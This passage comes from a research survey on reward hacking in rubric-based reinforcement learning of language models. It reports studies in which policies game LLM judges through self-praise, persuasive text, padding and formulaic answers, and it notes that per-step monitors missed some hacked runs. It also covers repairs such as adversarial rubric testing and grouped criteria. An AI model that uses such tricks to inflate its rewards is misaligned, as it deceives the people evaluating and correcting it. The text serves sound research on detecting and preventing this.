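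How often the policy produces a feature probably matters more. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept empty or formulaic answers. For each of 14 kinds of these answers, the researchers multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. For example, if the policy produces one kind once in 1,000 answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that kind earns 0.9 rewards per 1,000 answers. A kind that the policy produces once in 100 answers and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns 3, so the policy should exploit it first.

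The product correctly identified the exploited flaw in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6. Testing a judge for weaknesses therefore isn't enough to predict what a policy will learn, because the policy never writes answers that would trigger some of them. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced answers that exploited the judge naturally, so the team had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Control runs without these additions showed no exploitation within 300 steps. This is consistent with the two CHERRL settings where no hacking occurred. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature in those settings was too rare for the policy to find.

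Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. When the policy rarely solves a problem, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it a large advantage. On easy problems, many correct answers earn the same reward as the wrongly accepted one, so its advantage is small.

Once the policy in CHERRL found a feature, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct. Qwen3-4B produced this format only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with 95% or more for the other three features.

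The hacking damaged the skills the policy was supposed to be learning. Training on VerInstruct with the ordinary judge alone raised the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 33.3. With a planted bias, the score fell to 27.3 when the bias was for words or for format, and to 23.7 when it was for self-praise. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned self-praise dropped to 36.1, but those that learned the words or the warm closing ended at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting score. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a model compares whole answers, mostly did not show the damage. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on it, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bias.

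Hacking may not be visible in a single answer either. When Wang and colleagues used monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time, the monitors missed three of the six hacked runs. An agent that compared early answers with late ones, without access to the ordinary judge's score, detected hacking in all six and estimated its onset to within 20 steps on average.

CHERRL's planted bonus of 0.5 is large for a rubric score that runs from 0 to 1. The bonus is also added to the total, which makes CHERRL closer to a judge that gives one overall score than to one that returns only separate yes-or-no verdicts. The latter kind of judge can reward self-praise only by getting some of those verdicts wrong.

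### Judges that reason before they score

An obvious way to improve an overall score is to have the judge reason before giving it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents hacking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their strong training judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its outputs. Some learned to output only the score, while others learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning first. These judges then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

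Policies hacked the non-reasoning judges at every size. The policies' training reward climbed towards the maximum, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. With a larger judge in training, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking at any of the four strengths tested.

Giving the judge written criteria did not prevent hacking either. The team had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge, both when fine-tuning the judge and when training the policy. The judge's agreement with the reference rose from 87.8 to 89.7 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policy still hacked it. The judge in this test read the whole rubric and gave one score, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from giving a separate verdict on each criterion.

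With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the opposite seemed to happen. The reference judge's scores kept rising, then shot up after about 700 to 1,000 steps. This was a success by the usual test, in which a stronger judge checks the result.

The answers were bad despite their high scores from the reference judge. When Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a policy that started as Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently avoided the task and instead wrote text that led the judge to give a high score. GPT-OSS-120B gave such text high scores even though its instructions warned about it, and several rewrites of the instructions did not help. GPT-4.1 was also misled when it judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the same benchmark. It gave this small policy a score of 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

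Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict any of this. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference slightly more (87.8) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9), yet only the smaller one led to high reference scores. Reasoning judges that learned from the reference's scores but not from its reasoning led to ordinary hacking, which the reference judge could detect.

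A judge trained to copy another model's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so text that fools the judge also fools the model it learned from. This can't fully explain why the text also fools GPT-4.1, which had no part in training these judges. Some persuasive text seems to work on many models, and a policy seems to need a fairly good judge and a long training run to find it.

This makes the flat exploitation rates under GPT-OSS-120B less reassuring. In the medical and science runs, that model checked answers criterion by criterion, which may leave less room for persuasion than giving an overall score. But the medical run ended before step 500, and a longer run might have shown more exploitation, although step counts from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

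### What a stronger judge changes

A stronger judge usually makes exploitation slower and less severe. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The judges graded solutions as correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer. Across 12 pairs of policy and judge, judges that were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions at the start were exploited less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Within each family of models, the larger judge also did better.

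Size on its own guaranteed little. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters graded the smaller policy, and all of them came to accept many more wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |

The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were fluent and confidently worded, but had a faulty set-up or an arithmetic error, so a search for strange outputs would have missed them.

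There is also evidence that paying for the most accurate judge isn't necessary. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used 12 candidate judges to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics. Three frontier models then graded the policies. Two inexpensive choices of judge came within 1 to 3 points of the best available judge on average, and cost roughly a hundredth or less of what grading with the frontier models would have.

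Judges that agreed more with the frontier models did not reliably train better policies. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 37% on HealthBench, compared with 46% for Grok's. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same agreement on hard medical tasks (an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect), yet Gemma produced one of the best policies and Qwen3 left a policy worse than it had been before training. Very weak judges could also do harm. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with LFM2 24B, whose F1 was 0.54, ended well below its starting score.

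These results are easier to reconcile with the others if the kind of error matters as well as the number. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistake if a certain wording always triggers it, but not if the mistake is random, because nothing in the answer caused it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by building simple, consistent errors into a checker that was otherwise always right. Depending on the error, training slowed down, stalled at a lower level or collapsed. An agreement score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, and it is measured on answers that no policy has yet adapted to the judge.

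It is therefore safer for a developer to choose a judge by doing a trial training run and having people read some of the high-scoring answers from late in the run. A better judge is still worth having if the cheap one is as error-prone as GPT-4o-mini, because the policy can then train for longer and reach a higher peak quality. However, the better judge will still have the blind spots it shares with the models used to check it, and even a judge that made no errors would only apply the rubric as written.

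## How does a policy exploit what the criteria leave out?

A policy can exploit a gap in the criteria to earn more reward while its answers get worse, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in their medical run with the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the three reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

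The same models often chose a different winner on the same prompt depending on whether they had the rubric. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner both with and without it. On 304 of these (70%), the majority chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it. The opposite reversal happened on only 8.

The judges' ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

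| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, which explains much of the table. Even the fall in factual correctness partly reflects length, because the scale counts false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer almost three times as long, with the same share of false claims, gets a lower rating. The policy may therefore be no less accurate per claim than before, although a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false claims.

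Quality fell less with a stronger training judge. In a comparison of all four runs, which gives a slightly different figure for this run than the table does, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues say the stronger judge roughly halved the decline, but the decline shrank by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. GPT-OSS-120B also makes some errors, so the criteria may not account for all of the remaining loss.

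The damage was smaller on HealthBench, where the same policy's answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose by about 10 points during training, while its overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24. Scores on human-written criteria can therefore also improve when ratings without a rubric do not.

### Criteria that reward including something

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the policy's answers got longer and less accurate because the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what each checks, and compared how often the policy met them before and after training.

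| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement appears | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| The answer lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| The answer has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety warning or disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| The answer mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
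| The answer avoids certain content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| The answer's statements are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five kinds reward including something and carry 90.2% of the weight. The last two penalize faults and carry 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fits neither group. All the weights in this collection are positive, so an answer with a fault just loses the credit for avoiding it. One criterion that works this way is "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions."

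The policy met 42.5% of the criteria for inclusion by the end, up from 27.6%. These criteria carry 90.2% of the weight, so the increase added about 13 points to a reward out of 100. The policy met slightly fewer of the criteria against faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%), which lowered the reward by about 0.2 points.

A rubric could favor long answers if most of its criteria reward including facts. Suppose it has ten criteria of equal weight, nine for including certain facts and one for containing no false statement. If an extra claim has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion and a 10% chance of being false, the expected gain from adding it is 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the expected loss is at most 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01. Once the answer contains one false statement, further false statements don't lower the reward.

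The safety criteria show most clearly how a policy can satisfy a rubric without improving. The policy met far more of the criteria for warnings and disclaimers, yet the rubric-free judges rated its answers slightly less safe. It could meet a criterion such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider by adding the same sentence to every answer.

All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints. They subtracted each prompt's average over the checkpoints because hard prompts, on which the policy meets few criteria and makes many errors, would otherwise hide the relationship. When the policy met more criteria for inclusion, its answers contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). Meeting more criteria against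 faults had about zero correlation with the number of claims.

Those figures fit the explanation but don't establish it. Length, the number of claims and the criteria met all rise during training, so they would correlate in any case, and subtracting each prompt's average does not remove this shared trend. The team did not train a policy on reweighted criteria, and the formula that adds up the verdicts could also explain the result. Shan and Shao's survey lists the 90.2% share as the "mechanism" behind the longer answers, which is a firmer claim than Mahmoud and colleagues make.

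The policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't have shaped its answers. This makes HealthBench a weak test of how putting weight on faults affects a policy, even though its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to faults and the reversal occurred on only 33% of its prompts. A better test would be to train two policies with the same prompts and judge, but move weight towards faults for one of them.

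### Criteria that reward an unsupported answer

A criterion can also be wrong in itself. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes flawed criteria from missing ones because flawed criteria need to be rewritten and missing ones need to be added, and it argues for doing both during training. Qin and colleagues built ImpossibleRubrics, released in September 2026, to measure how often generated rubrics reward a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

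The benchmark has 169 tasks. Each combines a small set of documents with a question that presses for a firm conclusion the documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task also has a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must do and which claims it must not make. The test has four steps:

1. The criteria writer reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100. Its instructions do not mention that the question might be unanswerable.
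2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to get as high a score as possible, whether or not the answer is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one, without knowing which is which.
4. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

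One task asks for the probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. It demands a single percentage without hedging, and also full faithfulness to the documents. These come from a 2022 review that found no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. They give no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote this rubric, here in shortened form:

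| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage with one decimal place | 15 |
| Uses no hedging | 15 |
| Gives 0.0% for prevention, since there are no trials | 20 |
| Gives 0.0% or about 50% for hospital patients, citing the very uncertain evidence | 20 |
| Justifies the number with the definition of very-low-certainty evidence | 15 |
| Keeps the number consistent and explains how it follows | 10 |
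| Uses only the supplied documents | 5 |

The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents don't allow an estimate, scored 36. Under a note in the rubric, the judge had to give a refusal none of the 30 points for the first two criteria, so an honest answer could earn at most 70.

The mistake is in the third criterion, which treats a lack of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. A more accurate judge would have awarded those 20 points too. The request also contributed, because it asked for an unhedged number and the writer turned that into criteria.

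Qin and colleagues tested eleven criteria writers on 150 of the tasks. The attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics by the best writer, Claude Opus 5, and 26% of those by the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. For three Claude models, the rate was 52–60% on tasks where the documents contained too little evidence, and zero on tasks where the question rested on a false premise.

The team also turned each certificate into a rubric that gave zero to any answer with a forbidden claim. On 45 especially hard tasks, the attacker exploited none of these rubrics, whereas its success rates against the eleven writers' rubrics on the same tasks ranged from 36% to 98%. This result was nearly guaranteed because the rubric and the checker used the same certificate. It shows that a judge can enforce faithful criteria when it has them, but the writers had only the question and documents to work from.

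A generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Rubrics from seven of the eleven writers failed more often. Qin and colleagues suspect that an attacker can learn from specific criteria which false claim to make. But the comparison is noisy because it uses one rubric per task. When the team had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each task, its failure rate fell from 71% to 63%, and on 27 of the 45 tasks the attack worked against some of its rubrics but not others.

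Telling three writers to reward faithful handling of the evidence helped a little. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 would be unlikely to arise by chance, and even that result is weak after allowing for three comparisons.

All of these rates depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Opus 5, along with attacks that GPT-5.5 had written against them, and kept the judge's scores fixed. They then changed only the model that compared the attacks with the certificates:

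| Checker | Rubrics counted as exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 75.6% |

The other two checkers flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, so the main results may be too low. But GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the honest reference answers. Those answers omitted or misreported details that their certificates required, so the answers may be faulty rather than the checker too strict. No people labeled these attacks, so it's unclear which checker is most accurate.

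The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't. In a small test without an attacker, Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. The selected answer was honest on all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. It violated the certificate on the other 5, or 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random choice, so honest answers tended to score higher under the rubrics.

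Qin and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which applies much more optimization pressure than picking the best of five answers. Still, a policy would probably find it hard to learn to exploit a mistake in a single rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote 80 answers to each prompt, 16 in each of five passes through the data. A criterion that requires "0.0%" has no effect unless some of those answers contain that number. A bias that many rubrics share is more dangerous. If thousands of rubrics reward definite numbers or additional facts, the policy can learn to include them without seeing any of the rubrics.

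### Adding criteria against known tricks

The simplest repair is to add a criterion against a trick the policy has already used. In *AdvancedIF*, Meta's researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments, the policy misled the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers added two questions to every rubric: whether the response is clean, without oddities such as wordy self-evaluation, and whether it is complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

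The reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so an answer that failed either new criterion received no reward. With a weighted sum, the new criteria would have affected the reward much less.

The researchers tested this repair on a policy under reinforcement learning. The policy tended to write self-praise or overlong answers without the two criteria, and its answers were more coherent and relevant with them. The researchers illustrate the difference with an example but report no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The repair also shows that changing the criteria can compensate for a weakness in the judge, which had treated the self-praise as true.

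Criteria of this kind, like the one that Viswanathan and colleagues added against overviews, work only against faults that someone has already noticed.

### Learning criteria from excellent answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rubric mainly needs criteria that distinguish excellent answers from good ones, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest.

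Their argument starts from the best policy that training with a KL penalty can reach. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the scores of the untrained policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality of an answer with score $u$. The trained policy's average quality is then

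$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The exponential gives high scores far more influence than low ones. With $\beta = 0.1$ and scores spread evenly, the top tenth of the range carries 63% of the total weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%. A rubric can therefore rank most answers badly and do little harm, provided it ranks the best ones correctly. The even spread is a simplification, since a real rubric with a handful of criteria produces many ties.

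To find criteria that separate the best answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, compare two strong answers from other models, and turn the differences into new or revised criteria. In the full version, the rubric is used to score a pool of 16 answers from various models, GPT-4.1 compares the top two, and the process repeats. For one medical prompt, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis.

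The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting policies with Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model. The "good" answers in the table came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the single "excellent" pair came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
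| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four varied, excellent pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and chose the winners, so any bias common to both steps would raise the win rates. The HealthBench gain is better evidence because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

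Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer, so their results are the most informative about reward hacking among these repairs. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, the win rate and benchmark scores peaked early and then dropped quickly. With the fully refined rubrics, both stayed high much longer, but over-optimization still appeared late in training.

Even the fully refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on the better of two strong answers only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial rubrics, with ties counted as wrong.

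This method may also do little to fix the shortage of criteria that penalize faults. In the health data, the most common change was to require explicit statements or justifications (16.7% of refinements), while only 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. Comparing excellent answers produced fewer of these penalties than comparing good ones, probably because excellent answers rarely contain the padding and false claims that a policy may learn to produce.

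### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those faults by writing bad answers on purpose. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The method, from October 2026, runs in rounds. An attacker reads the rubric, writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. The answer counts only if one judge gives it full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the criteria. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without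 an accepted revision.

Letting the attacker read the rubric is useful here because the aim is to find as many faults as possible before training, not to estimate how often a policy would exploit them. But one model plays every role except the judge that applies the rubric, so a fault this model doesn't recognize will survive all the rounds.

The team first tested the rubrics on fixed pairs of answers, where one answer is known to be better. Rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote directly picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Attack and repair raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. The gain was smaller when the attacker didn't write deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4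 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests), so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

The team also used the rubrics to train three small policies on 2,000 real user requests. The table gives their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, after a correction for answer length:

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* method | Attack and repair |
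|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Attack and repair gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The advantage was small for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three policies. For Qwen2.5-7B, the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics did slightly better before the correction for length and worse after it. This suggests that these rubrics encouraged longer answers, as one would expect if most of their criteria reward including something.

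The trained policies also improved on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Attack and repair raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.0 for the *Chasing the Tail* method. Training did not use the physicians' criteria, so the policy is unlikely to have achieved this gain by exploiting its own rubrics.

Yang and colleagues rightly call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, because they compared the policies only after training and did not track whether reward and quality diverged during it. Training was also short, at about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 requests in batches of 128). In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the reference judges' reward kept rising until about step 250, so a run of 47 updates could easily end before any decline begins. Training on the repaired rubrics for several hundred steps, with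 rubric-free judges checking the answers along the way, would be a much harder test.

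## Can the formula that combines the verdicts be exploited too?

A policy can exploit a weighted sum by missing the criterion that matters most and making up the points on several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Suppose a parent asks about a newborn with a fever, and the rubric gives 10 points for saying to go to hospital now and 3 points for each of five minor tips, such as offering fluids. An answer with only the five tips earns 15 points, while one with only the urgent advice earns 10. Every criterion is reasonable, and a perfect judge would give the same scores.

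The paper, from September 2026, tests whether policies learn to do this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, using Doubao-mini as the judge and three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the policies on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on a separate set that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training used neither set, but coverage is closer to what the training rubrics reward.

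Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8B policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The trained 4B policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which was to avoid a long-winded referral. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so a short run is not necessarily safe.

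### What the controls rule out

The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as before, so length is an obvious suspect. The researchers tested this and several other explanations while keeping the weighted sum:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
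| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. The stronger KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

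The length test is less conclusive than the paper suggests, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained policy's. Among the medical 4B set-ups with reinforcement learning, all those that averaged above 45 on appropriateness over their three seeds also averaged under 5,000 characters per answer.

The choice of grader does not explain the fall either. GPT-5.6-luna's scores were lower overall but fell by a similar amount, from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores from Doubao-lite, which is in the same family as the training judge, fell by only 8.2 points. On a large set of physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

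In the last control, the researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate answers that RubricHub supplies, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so light selection with a rubric did no visible harm. The training data is therefore not at fault, but the criteria still could be, because imitation optimizes against them far less than reinforcement learning does.

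### Making criteria hold together

In the most informative experiment, the researchers kept the criteria word for word and changed only the aggregation rule, which recovered about a third of the loss. They sorted each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and told the judge to credit a group only if all its criteria held. All three seeds with grouping (31.9 to 38.8) scored higher than all three with the plain sum (24.3 to 28.4). Grouping recovered a similar share of the loss for the 8B policy.

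A short derivation shows why grouping changes what a policy learns. Suppose a rubric has three criteria of equal weight, and the policy meets them independently with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The expected rewards under a sum and under a conjunction, where all three must hold, are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}] = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + p_3}{3}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{and}}] = p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

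Differentiating with respect to $p_3$ gives the value of getting better at the third criterion:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_3} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{and}}]}{\partial p_3} = p_1\,p_2$$

Let the probabilities be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with the essential criterion last. The expected reward is 0.667 under the sum and 0.162 under the conjunction. Raising one probability by 0.1 then adds the following:

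| Criterion | Current probability | Gain under the sum | Gain under the conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First easy criterion | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Second easy criterion | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Essential criterion | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.081 |

Under the sum, progress on any criterion adds the same reward, so the policy gains most by improving whatever is easiest. The conjunction instead rewards progress on the essential criterion 4.5 times as much as progress on an easy one. The paper notes that this comparison describes the objective and does not prove what an optimizer will do.

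The conjunction makes some groups of answers useless for training, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. With eight answers per prompt, the chance that none meets all three criteria, so that all receive the same reward, is $(1 - 0.162)^8$, or 24%. If the essential criterion held only 2% of the time, the chance would be 88%. In one variant that merged each rubric into a single item, all the answers in a group received the same reward in about two-thirds of groups.

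### Reading the incentive before training

The incentive is also visible without any training. The researchers edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The last column shows results for ProRubric, the paper's own method.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
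| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the formula summed the verdicts, naming an item raised the reward far more than deleting the key advice lowered it. These rubrics have around 30 criteria, so an average criterion is worth only about 3 points, whatever its medical importance.

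Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, but deleting the key advice still barely lowered the reward. The derivation suggests that this is because an answer that fails another criterion in the group has already lost the group's credit. Grouping therefore gives a policy little incentive to keep the key advice in a weak answer.

### ProRubric and its limits

In ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria into two to five "dimensions" before training and rewrites each dimension as a short paragraph. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the dimension earns no credit, regardless of what else the answer contains. The judge returns one verdict per dimension, and each dimension carries the combined weight of its original criteria.

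One training prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four dimensions: recognizing an emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected examinations (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the first dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, and its average over seven benchmarks was slightly better than the weighted sum's (46.9 versus 45.6). But its appropriateness is still far below the untrained policy's 54.1. The reward still adds up scores across dimensions, so extra material can increase it, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters.

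Judges given no rubric disagreed on whether the ProRubric policy was better than the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the untrained policy in 33% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna picked it in 80%.

The strict conjunction may not explain the improvement. When the researchers let each dimension earn partial credit, appropriateness was almost the same, at 36.3. It fell to 34.5 when they removed most of the failure clauses. ProRubric also rewrites the criteria, so its results don't isolate the effect of the formula as cleanly as grouping the criteria without changing their wording does.

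### Letting the judge combine the criteria

A simpler alternative is to drop the formula and let the judge give one overall score after reading the whole rubric. Gunjal and colleagues named this implicit aggregation, to distinguish it from explicit aggregation, which computes a weighted sum of separate verdicts. They got their best results from the implicit version and warned that fixed sums can be brittle.

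The medical experiments show the same pattern. With the original, unrewritten criteria and one overall score, appropriateness reached 36.7 and coverage 34.9, nearly the same as with ProRubric. At 8B, the overall score did slightly better than ProRubric (47.6 versus 45.8). In science, however, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with an average of 7.5 for ProRubric.

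In a test by Gunjal and colleagues, full rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 37.2%. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

An overall score doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, so a developer can't trace a bad reward to a particular verdict. It also gives persuasive text more opportunity to influence the judge. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies hacked a judge that read a rubric and returned a single score. Implicit aggregation may therefore reduce compensation between criteria but make the judge easier to exploit.

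### Strict rules do not always win

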